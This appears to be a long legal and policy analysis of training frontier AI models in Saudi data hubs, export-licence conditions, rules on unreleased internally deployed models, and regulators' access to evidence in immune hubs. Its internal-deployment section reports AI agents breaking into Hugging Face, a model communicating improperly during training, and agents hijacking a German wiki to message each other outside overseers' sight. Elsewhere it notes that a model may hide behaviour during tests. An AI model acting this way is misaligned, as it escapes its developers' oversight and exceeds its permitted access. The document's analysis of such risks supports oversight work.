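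### The Saudi authorisation

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have received a comparable rule. Its main approval is still the one the U.S. Commerce Department gave Humain in November 2025 for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that the approval depends on Humain meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS said it would monitor. The department has not published these requirements, and people familiar with the approvals would not describe the specific security conditions to Hawkins (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*). A separate rule on chips for China requires the company that receives them to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. Humain may have to do something similar before renting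 machines to a developer.

Humain plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, according to the Saudi Gazette. If each unit is roughly one chip, the 2025 authorisation covers about 6% of the plan. Humain will need further approvals, which gives Washington some influence over how the company uses the chips it already has.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be a template for other Gulf countries. If BIS adopted a similar rule for Saudi Arabia, American developers on the list could build clusters outside Riyadh without applying for each shipment. That would speed up construction, but BIS could no longer set new conditions with each shipment.

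### Chips as a bargaining tool

A draft rule from early 2026 would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) noted that this would give American officials broad control over whether other countries could build facilities for training AI models. Foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, according to Freifeld. For 200,000 chips or more, the foreign country might have had to invest in American data centres or provide security guarantees.

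The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. An official said it had only ever been a draft. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security.

The investment condition supports the criticism that chip rules are bargaining tools. Saudi money for a data centre in Ohio would not make a model trained in Riyadh any safer or its weights any harder to steal. The UAE rule is open to the same criticism, since BIS justifies it partly by citing more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the Gulf approvals as part of a broader policy of "Compute Diplomacy".

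Bargaining can still produce useful security terms. A host government that wants American chips may agree to inspections, customer checks and protection against theft that it would otherwise reject. But the terms can change with the relationship, and the public often cannot see them. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

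Congress has also tried to use chip exports for economic ends. In 2025, the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers give American buyers priority over customers in China and certain other countries, but it would not have restricted what anyone trained on the chips. Congress left it out of the final law.

### Could a chip licence require safety tests?

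None of the published export rules requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, write a safety framework or report an incident. A licensed operator could secure its chips and still rent them to an approved American customer that did no safety testing. Humain's unpublished reporting requirements might cover large training runs, but they more likely concern where the chips are and who the customers are.

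BIS already attaches conditions to licences and could add more. A licence for the Riyadh cluster could require the operator to tell BIS about any planned run above 10^26 operations and to rent only to developers that agree to government testing before release. The Commerce Department already has model evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who could do the testing. These conditions would apply to Saudi and American developers alike, and a hub agreement with Singapore could not remove them. They would give Washington more authority over an offshore run than any statute in force does.

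A developer could challenge conditions about ordinary product safety, because Congress passed the export control statute to protect national security and foreign policy. Requirements to test whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks would be easier to defend. Strict conditions could also push Gulf buyers towards Chinese chips, although the best of these are slower than Nvidia's and, in BIS's view, may be illegal to use.

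Enforcement may be the larger problem. BIS can seek fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. For 35,000 GB300s, that would far exceed the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53. But BIS has to find the violation first, and political considerations can delay its response. Lau and colleagues, citing Reuters, report that more than 100 companies had interagency approval to be added to the Entity List by June 2026, but that BIS had published no additions since October. Kessler had reportedly held the additions back to avoid raising tensions with China.

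BIS also has little time to stop a training run once the chips have arrived. Before delivery, it can prevent the run by refusing a licence. Afterwards, it can threaten to withhold the next shipment, but the cluster already in Riyadh needs only 33 days to pass 10^26 operations.

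## Models trained abroad and never released

Suppose the San Francisco company finishes its two-month run outside Riyadh and never offers the model to anyone. Its engineers use it to write code, run experiments and plan the next training run. It may be the company's most capable model, but several frontier AI rules apply only once a model is offered to customers.

### What counts as internal deployment

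Internal deployment means that a developer uses its own model inside the company without offering it to outsiders. This definition comes largely from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the AI safety group Apollo Research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the model must be doing useful work, which distinguishes internal deployment from development. Several other activities look similar from outside because they also give the public no access to the model.

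| What the company does with the Riyadh model | Who has access | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it further and measures its abilities | Its researchers | Research and development |
| Lets an outside firm look for dangerous behaviour | The firm, for testing only | Private testing |
| Has it write software and design experiments | Its staff | Internal deployment |
| Lets five banks use it early | The banks | Limited release |
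| Sells market reports that the model wrote | Its staff; customers get only the reports | Internal deployment, with an outside product |

The hardest distinction to make is between research and internal deployment. Companies study a model in research and use it as a tool in internal deployment, but an engineer who asks a half-trained model to fix a bug in its own training code is doing both. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day without any single moment of deployment. A workable test is whether other work at the company depends on the model's output.

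Limited release is easier to identify. Under SB 53, the five banks would trigger a transparency report and the testing firm would not.

EU product law generally treats a transfer between two legal persons as a possible supply, even within a corporate group. If a Singaporean subsidiary trains a model and its American parent uses it, the model may therefore have been supplied, although most people would call that use internal. A company that sets up a subsidiary to change which law applies in a Virtual Hub could weaken its claim that the model never left the company.

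### The argument for a gap

The worry about unreleased models can be set out as an argument:

1. Some legal duties begin only when a model enters a market.
2. A developer can use a model internally for months before it enters any market, or without its ever doing so.
3. Serious harm can arise during that time, through theft of the weights, loss of control or automated AI research.
4. So a training run can produce a dangerous model that no rule covers.

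The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. The first premise concerns *some* duties, and a developer could be free of those and still have others. The argument works only if every rule that applies to the developer takes effect at market entry, which depends on where the company has its headquarters, staff and customers. The second and third premises are about AI companies in general, and the evidence for them is good.

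### How long companies use models before release

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), which collects such cases from the companies' own safety documents. Anthropic wrote that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release. Pistillo also cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The whole Riyadh run is also about two months long.

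The difference seems to have persisted through the year. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026, and found an average gap of about 5 points on a capabilities index. The points are hard to translate into practical ability. But the chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the gap reflects internal deployment, not just private testing.

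In October, Retraction Watch reported, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released to the public. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures how much research the company delegates to AI, not how long it holds a model back. Still, it shows why a company might be content never to sell a model. If the model speeds up research that much, the company can profit from using it internally.

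Some models may stay internal because their developers are afraid to release them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who believe the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Employees' fears are weak evidence of what the models can do, but better evidence that the companies have strong models they may never release, which is enough to support the second premise.

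### What can go wrong before release

Theft is the simplest risk. Someone can steal the weights from the Riyadh cluster as soon as they exist, whether or not the developer has customers.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an example of loss of control. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, according to which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Zhang Ying (2026), in a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, reports that safety experts looking into OpenAI's conduct found an earlier warning. During testing in May, staff had noticed the model communicating in ways it should not have, but they let the training continue, and the behaviour became part of the weights. If that account is right, the best time to intervene was during training, well before release.

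In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages in roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or any regulator. Nobody has shown measurable harm, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the agents ran on a released model. The case is still worrying for internal deployment, because outsiders could find the agents only through the traces left on a public website.

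Automated research is harder to judge because the harm would come later, through the models that an internal model helps to build. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change code and start training runs. A customer's chatbot can do neither. Outsiders can learn little about this. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

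Internal deployment removes one large risk, misuse by strangers, and a few thousand employees are much easier to watch than millions of customers. But limiting access to employees helps little if the danger comes from the model itself or from someone who steals it.

### The EU: when internal use counts as market entry

The first premise looks strongest in the EU, where duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the Union market. The Next Web and Zhang both conclude that the AI Act has a gap for models that are never released. Andrš warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are outside its scope. The disagreement is mostly about a single recital.

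Recital 97, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, contains four statements about a developer's own model:

- If the developer builds the model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties should not apply if the developer uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
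- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines list using a model in internal processes as an example of placing it on the market, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect people's rights in the Union. In the Commission's view, a developer can therefore place a model on the market without giving any outsider access to it.

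Pistillo reaches a similar result from the first statement. Employees usually use a model through a coding assistant or research agent, which combines the model with software and permissions. The Act calls that combination a system. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market. Pistillo considers this more persuasive than extending "placing on the market" to cover internal use, which would leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

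Both routes still require a connection with the Union. Suppose the San Francisco company sells an older chatbot in France but never releases the Riyadh model.

| How the company uses the Riyadh model | Has it entered the Union market? |
|---|---|
| To check every message French users send to the chatbot | Probably, as essential to a service |
| To screen job applicants in Lyon | Probably, because it affects their rights |
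| As a coding assistant for engineers in Paris | Arguably, as own use in the Union |
| To write market reports that it sells to clients in Milan | Probably, on the Commission's view |
| To design its next model, with all staff in San Francisco | Probably not |
| To run a service sold only in Saudi Arabia | No |

The Commission's view extends to the reports for Milan, because the company could not write them without the model, although the customers never use it. A court might object that the company has supplied only reports on the Union market, not a model. Article 2(1)(c) would not bring the model under the Act in that case, because it covers only systems. OpenAI's mathematics papers are a weaker case for coverage, because research published free of charge is not obviously a product or service to anyone.

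Much also depends on the meaning of "essential", which the guidelines do not seem to define. The company could argue that its engineers would manage without the Riyadh model, only more slowly. That is plausible for a coding assistant that saves an hour a day, but less so once a model leads a quarter of the research. Even then, the research is for a product that does not exist yet, so it would be a stretch to call it a process essential for providing a service.

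The recital's third statement, that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the duties, could matter more than the rest. The Act would presume that a model as large as the Riyadh one has systemic risk, so the exception for purely internal processes may not apply to it. The engineers in Paris would then bring the model under the Act even if they used it only to tidy old code. The statement could also mean only that these models get no concessions once they are on the market. The second reading fits the articles better, since Article 2 covers providers who place models on the market and has no separate rule for models with systemic risk.

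Pistillo's argument has a similar weakness. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting *systems* into service, but for *models* it mentions only placing them on the market, and a recital cannot add to an article. Pistillo replies that this reading would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of weak, specialised systems but not of its most capable ones. This is a good argument about what the legislature should have wanted, and a court may well accept it for a company that runs a European service on an unreleased model. It does not help the Commission reach a lab whose staff and customers are all outside the Union.

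Even if a court accepts the Commission's view, the Commission may not learn much about models used only internally. Many large developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act. Signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life. But according to Kwon and Casper, they owe the Commission a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly gets the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The developer of the Riyadh model would also have to decide for itself whether its internal use counted as market entry, and it has an interest in deciding that it did not.

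### Would a lab in a hub qualify for the research exemptions?

The Act has two main exemptions for research. Article 2(8) covers work on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Article 2(6) covers the use of a model for research, but only if the developer built it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development.

The first exemption clearly covers the Riyadh run if the company has not yet put the model to use. At least on Pistillo's reading, the exemption ends when internal deployment begins, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A company is no longer just testing an AI model that designs experiments for 500 engineers.

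The company probably could not rely on Article 2(6) on the ground that its engineers use the model for research. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and a commercial developer that uses one model to build the next is working on a product. Pistillo looks for the boundary in the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under that regulation, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes trials in a pilot plant or in full production. Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose.

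A small model that a lab trains to deceive, in order to study deception, would pass both tests, as would a model built only to let researchers trace its internal calculations. The Riyadh model fails the purpose test, and a run on 35,000 chips seems too large to count as laboratory scale. But scale is the weaker test. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and clearly does science, and the EU's data protection law treats even privately funded research as scientific.

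A non-profit institute would have a strong claim to the exemption, despite the size of the run, if it rented the same cluster to train a model solely for studying the climate and used the model for nothing else. It would lose that claim if it also let its fundraising staff use the model to write letters, because research would no longer be the sole purpose.

Official guidance on the research exemptions may eventually help. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, stakeholders have asked for more detail, but mainly for pre-clinical research and medical products. This suggests that frontier labs are not the priority.

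Many labs in a hub will not need an exemption. A Saudi company that trains and uses its model only in Riyadh, for example, has not put anything into service in the Union. Applying French law in the hub would not change that by itself, for much the same reason that it would not make the hub part of the Union market. The exemptions matter to companies that already have a European office or service. Those companies will usually find it hard to show that research is a model's only purpose.

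### California's reports on internal use

California's SB 53 addresses internal use directly, so it does not depend on a broad reading of "release." A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" within the company.

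The developer then sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. For the Riyadh model, a useful summary might cover what the model could do to help with a cyberattack, which permissions the engineers had given it, whether it had tried to avoid monitoring and how the company had responded. SB 53 does not require any of these details. Kwon and Casper stress that the office receives summaries, not test results or logs, and cannot check them independently.

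The public does not see the summaries either. The office must provide a confidential way to submit them, according to the statutory text at CounselStack, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Kwon and Casper note that the office or the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies and other state bodies, though the wording covers incident reports more clearly than these summaries. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the office can at least compare what a company predicted with what later went wrong.

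The three-month interval is long compared with the pace of development. If the San Francisco company sends a summary on 28 February and its engineers start using the Riyadh model on 1 March, the next summary is not due until the end of May. If the model has the typical two-month lead over public models, the company could release it or replace it with a better one before the office had read anything about its internal use. Kwon and Casper add that a company may retrain an internal model every few days without any single change being large enough to prompt a new assessment under the company's own criteria.

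"Extensively" is also undefined. It could plausibly describe use by ten engineers who run the model day and night, or by 5,000 who each ask it one question a week. In practice, the company will choose the meaning, and it can choose one that postpones the review.

These weaknesses reduce the quality of the regulation, but the San Francisco company is still regulated. Its duties in California begin with the training run and continue through internal use, so the first premise of the gap argument is false for this company there. The summary doesn't have to include the training location, so the office might read about the model's risks without learning that the model was trained in Riyadh.

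### New York, Illinois and China

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same provisions, and from 2027 summaries will go to the new office in the state's financial regulator. A never-released model can easily meet the Act's territorial condition, for instance if analysts in a Manhattan office use it over the internet. New York's disclosure statements also make it easier for New York than for California to know whom to ask, but Kwon and Casper point out that the statements do not reveal which internal models a company has.

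Illinois lists development itself among the activities it regulates, as Zhang notes, and it too relies on risk assessments of internal use. Its annual audit could fix the main defect of the other two laws, which is that a company can describe careful controls on its Riyadh model and expect nobody to check them. The Illinois auditor will also check the commitments about internal models in a company's framework.

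China's Interim Measures exempt internal use, so a Hangzhou company could let 20,000 employees use a model for years without having to file anything under them. Selling the model's output would probably not change this. A company that publishes a novel written by the model, for example, has not offered readers a service that generates content, although other Chinese rules on publishing would apply.

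At the US federal level, the FRONTIER Act's requirement to report on internal use is still only a proposal. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has an unintended gap. It would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code and weights, and would bar developers who refused from deploying their models. Kwon and Casper observe that the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that never meant to release the model.

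The gap is therefore narrower than the argument suggests. It covers Chinese companies that keep their models in-house, and companies such as a Saudi lab with no office or customers in the EU or the three American states. The law leaves almost no gap for most of the largest American developers, although regulators may know very little about what those developers do.

### The case against regulating before release

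In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. There are several serious reasons to be careful about that.

One argument against regulating unreleased models is that it could hinder research. Developers produce many versions of a model during training and discard most of them. If each version needed an assessment before an engineer could use it, the paperwork could overwhelm research, including safety research. Kwon and Casper, who favour closer attention to internal deployment, accept that a poorly placed threshold could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

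Rules on internal use could also change the incentive to release. A company that is nervous about a model can now keep it in-house, use it cautiously and study it. Brinton proposes that labs should be allowed to use only publicly released models for their research, so that the public can at least see what is driving progress. That would end the secrecy, but it would also pressure companies to release models they considered dangerous, the same models that worry Mills's sources, because they would otherwise get no research benefit from them.

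A waiting period avoids that problem. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of each version's weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed time. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because blocking it would encourage developers to save fewer versions for testing. An auditor could approve early use in an emergency. The rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait.

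A ten-day delay is modest for a model that took two months to train, but a ninety-day delay is much harder to justify, because a competitor in a state without the rule could start using an equally good model three months earlier. A strict rule in one country therefore makes a hub under another country's law more attractive, particularly to a company that doesn't need to sell the model anywhere.

Reporting duties are easier to defend than waiting periods or licences. A quarterly summary is a small burden for a large developer, does not delay research and gives a government some chance of noticing a problem before release. It would be more useful with a definition of "extensive" use and an outside check like the one in Illinois. Offshore runs complicate verification most. An auditor in California could receive the fingerprint of the Riyadh model by email, but it would not show whether engineers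 were already using the model.

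## Regulators' access to records and models inside immune zones

An auditor would need the cluster's access logs to find out whether the San Francisco company's engineers are already using the Riyadh model. A government can get such records by ordering someone to hand them over or by sending officials into the data centre to take them. An order works if the recipient is under the government's jurisdiction and controls the records, wherever the records are stored. Entry requires authority over the site, which a hub's immunities can take away even from Saudi officials. This difference decides most cases, because regulators in Sacramento or Brussels don't need to enter a building in Riyadh if the company will hand over the evidence.

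### What regulators would look for

| Evidence | What it could show | Where it probably is |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model can do | The cluster, perhaps with a copy in the developer's own storage |
| Training logs | The size and dates of the run, and what went wrong | The cluster, and dashboards that engineers read in San Francisco |
| Training data | Whether it includes personal data or works whose owners opted out | Storage next to the cluster |
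| Test results | Dangerous capabilities | The developer's offices, and any outside testers |
| Safety documents | What the developer promised to do | Headquarters |
| Access and billing records | Who rented the chips, and when | The operator's systems |

The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Its 33 trillion tokens of training text would take up roughly 130 terabytes. A developer can therefore easily keep the weights in two countries but has less reason to duplicate the data. To keep the weights away from regulators, it could store them only in the hub and let its engineers use the model remotely. It could hardly do the same with safety documents, which its staff need every day and which California requires it to publish in part.

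The operator's records may be the hardest to get, because the developer may have no right to them.

### The Commission's powers over a provider

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the Act's enforcement, since the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about how companies trained their models. The power covers only providers, so the Commission could tell the San Francisco company to request the Saudi operator's logs under its rental contract, but it could not use Article 91 to order the operator to produce them.

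*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or when the office is investigating systemic risks. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then request access to the model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

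The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out the access the Commission can request. This can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while officials are using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the officials' tests, so the company cannot see which weaknesses they are looking for.

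This is a wide power, but it does not let officials enter a building by force. The Commission can inspect business premises in competition cases, and it has a similar power over large online platforms. The AI Act gives it no equivalent for general-purpose models, so it can access hosting infrastructure only if the provider arranges it. The Riyadh cluster could also fall outside the term "hosting" if the company moved the finished weights to another data centre.

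A provider might argue that the regulation goes further than the Act, because Article 92 mentions source code but not weights or infrastructure. The Commission would answer that weights and infrastructure are both "technical means". That answer is convincing for weights, since some tests are impossible without them, but less convincing for a visit to a data centre.

### The authorised representative

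Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market there. Under Article 54, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives the AI Office the information it needs to verify compliance. The office can address the representative as well as the provider, or instead of the provider. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

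The representative gives the Commission easy access to some of the evidence from a hub. The documentation describes the model's design, the training process, the data and computation used, and, for models with systemic risk, the testing. It does not include the weights or the raw logs, so if the Commission suspects that the description is false, it still needs evidence from Riyadh to check it against.

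The representative must resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. Its resignation warns the office but leaves the Commission without a contact in the Union just as a dispute begins. The Act's fines for these models fall on the provider, so the Commission cannot simply fine the representative for a refusal in Riyadh. But the provider would need a new representative before it could lawfully place its next model on the market.

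Some evidence comes from customers, because companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A French app company that received misleading documentation could send it to the Commission, which would not need access to the hub's files to get it.

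### California and the Federal Trade Commission

SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect a data centre, but California's Government Code lets the attorney general subpoena documents and witnesses during an investigation. Ordinary court rules allow further demands after a lawsuit begins. Both apply to the San Francisco company. SB 53 also protects employees who manage serious safety risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, and such an employee can describe what happened on the cluster even if the logs stay in Riyadh.

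On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that a spokesperson confirmed the demands but gave no further details.

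The FTC can use a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena, to obtain documents, information and testimony, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. If the company refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Testimony is especially useful for an offshore run because an executive in San Francisco can say what a test showed even if the only written report is in a hub. According to Curi's source, the FTC planned to question top executives about their products.

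The FTC's authority depends on unfair or deceptive practices, so it is not a general power to investigate training. If the company told customers that it tested every model before internal use, the FTC could demand the Riyadh test results to check. The same demand would be harder to justify for a model that had no customers and about which the company had made no claims. The October investigation concerns incidents involving unreleased models, which suggests that the FTC takes a fairly broad view of its authority, though a court might not share that view.

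### "Possession, custody or control"

American subpoenas normally cover documents in the recipient's "possession, custody or control", wherever they are stored. Federal courts disagree about what control means. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the appeals court that covers California required a legal right to obtain the documents. It refused to make an American accounting firm produce papers held by a Swiss firm in the same international network, because the American firm had no right to demand them. Courts in New York often ask whether the recipient has the practical ability to get the documents.

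The San Francisco company controls its weights on the rented machines under either test, because it owns the weights and can download them. It would usually also control the files of a wholly owned Singaporean subsidiary, since it can give the subsidiary's directors orders. A contractual right to audit the operator's logs probably satisfies the California court's test for control of those logs. Without that right, a New York court might still find that the company controls them if the operator usually gives large customers whatever they ask for.

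A developer could try to limit its own control over files in the hub by agreeing in the contract that only the operator may export them. It could then tell an American court that it had no legal right to a copy. The court would probably look at what the parties actually did, and if the developer's engineers regularly downloaded the latest version of its model, the developer would have trouble arguing that it could not give the FTC a copy.

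### What the CLOUD Act covers

The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies the same idea to companies that store or process data for others. It followed a dispute over a US warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. An appeals court had held that existing law did not extend to data abroad, and Congress changed it before the Supreme Court could decide the case. A provider under US jurisdiction must now produce customer data that it possesses or controls, wherever the data is stored.

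If an American cloud company ran the Riyadh cluster, prosecutors with a warrant could order it to disclose a customer's files, probably including model weights. The underlying statute covers material that a customer sent electronically and material that a service created by processing it, and a newly trained model reasonably fits the second category. This is more open to dispute if engineers brought the training data on hard drives, as Chinese engineers reportedly did in Kuala Lumpur.

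The act does not give the United States authority over a Saudi provider with no American business. It also does not cover weights that the San Francisco company keeps on its own machines, because the company is not storing them for the public. An ordinary subpoena could still reach those weights. The act mainly helps criminal investigators, so the FTC would normally go to the developer.

A provider can ask a court to cancel an order if the customer is foreign and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia and Singapore do not appear to have such an agreement, so a provider in either hub would have to rely on the general rules about conflicting foreign laws.

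### What inviolability protects

Inviolability protects against entry, search and seizure by the host state's officials. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, they cannot enter an embassy without the head of mission's consent, and the embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are. The convention was written for embassies, and it is doubtful whether a rack of servers in a commercial building counts as embassy premises.

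Estonia had this problem when it wanted to keep backup copies of government data in Luxembourg. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Laura Kask says that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the convention in court. It signed a separate agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017. Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" there in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

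The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) contains the full text of the Estonian agreement:

- **Premises (Article 3).** Luxembourg officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, which they can presume in a fire or other dangerous emergency.
- **Equipment (Article 5).** Estonia's machines and licences are immune from every form of legal process.
- **Data (Article 6).** Everything that Estonia stores there counts as its archives and is exempt from search and seizure.
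- **Purpose (Article 7).** Estonia may not use the premises in a way that is incompatible with the agreement or international law.

The emergency exception is wider than anything in the Vienna Convention, but it would not help an investigator much, because firefighters could enter the room but the files on the servers would still be protected as archives. Terminating the agreement would not give investigators access either. Termination takes 24 months, and even then Luxembourg may hand the archives only to a representative of Estonia.

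Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. The agreement also gives no immunity to individuals. A Luxembourg court could therefore summon an Estonian technician as a witness, although Estonia might object to questions about the content of its archives. The Saudi draft is broader and offers immunities to a Private Hub's staff as well as its premises and data.

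The agreement binds only Luxembourg and Estonia. If a contractor in Paris held a copy of an Estonian file, the ban on entering the room in Luxembourg would not stop a French court from ordering the contractor to produce it. Estonia would need some other legal basis to object, and might claim state immunity for itself or confidentiality for the file. Similarly, inviolability in Riyadh would prevent Saudi police from entering the premises but would not excuse a company in San Francisco from answering a subpoena.

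### How much each type of hub protects

Even if Yates is right that the draft gives an Extended Hub a Private Hub's immunities by default, the data inside may belong to a private company. If the Saudi agreement copied Estonia's wording, the guest state's archives would include only what that state itself stored. A customer's model weights would then depend on the building's protection, which would not cover copies the customer made elsewhere.

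The operator of an Extended Hub may also be easier to reach than its machines. EnterpriseAM says the operator runs the hub in compliance with Saudi law, while the guest state oversees the law that applies to hosted data. If so, a Saudi authority could order the operator to produce a customer list or a rental contract from its office in Riyadh, without entering the hub.

Saudi Arabia's promised help with foreign orders in a Virtual Hub could sometimes give a regulator better access than it would have in an ordinary Saudi data centre. But O'Connell says the help is for "final and executable" orders. An FTC demand is not a final court order, so the agency would probably have to win in court first and then wait for any appeal. The draft also lets foreign authorities issue orders to preserve evidence, but these are the least likely to be "final" because they are usually urgent and temporary.

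It is also unclear whether the European Commission could use this route if France were the designated state. According to Pinsent Masons, the draft gives jurisdiction to the "competent courts and public authorities" of the designated state. The Commission enforces the AI Act in France but is not a French authority. Saudi Arabia could treat the Commission as one or insist on an order from a French court.

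| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Saudi officials enter and seize files? | No, and emergency entry is not a search | Depends on the agreement, perhaps no by default | No immunity prevents it, but foreign law governs the content |
| Can the state whose law applies obtain files? | Yes, it runs the hub | Probably, through the operator | Yes, with Saudi help for final orders |
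| Can another state order its own company to produce files? | Yes, but the company may not control them | Yes | Yes |

### An example: evaluating a model in a Private Hub

Suppose Singapore's government has a Private Hub outside Riyadh, where the San Francisco company trains a model as the government's contractor. Singapore then lets the company sell API access to a bank in Paris, whose requests travel to the hub and back. This may conflict with the rule that a Private Hub is for the guest government's sole use, but that is for Saudi Arabia to decide. The company has placed the model on the EU market, so the Commission has authority over the company as a provider.

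The AI Office hears that the model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks and sends the company an Article 91 request. The company produces its safety documents from San Francisco but withholds the detailed test logs, saying they belong to Singapore. After consulting the AI Board, the Commission decides to evaluate the model and requests several kinds of access.

| Access requested | What it would take | Likely response |
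|---|---|---|
| An API without the usual safety refusals | A connection over the internet | The company can probably provide it |
| Inspection of the model's internal state | Special software on the hub's machines | Singapore might agree under supervision |
| A copy of the weights | Copying about a terabyte out of the hub | Singapore refuses |
| Inspection of the machines | A visit to Riyadh | Singapore refuses |

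The Commission could answer many of its questions by using the API. The company already sends the model's output to Paris, so it could hardly claim that Singaporean secrecy rules forbid sending the same output to Brussels. But the Commission cannot use an API to check whether the weights are well protected, and it may not discover a behaviour that the model hides during tests.

The Commission cannot ask Saudi Arabia to fetch the weights, because Saudi Arabia has promised not to enter the hub. It could negotiate with Singapore instead. A sensible compromise would let independent experts test the weights inside the hub, on machines with no outside connection, and take away only their results. The implementing regulation could accommodate this, since it lets the Commission appoint experts and set the conditions of access.

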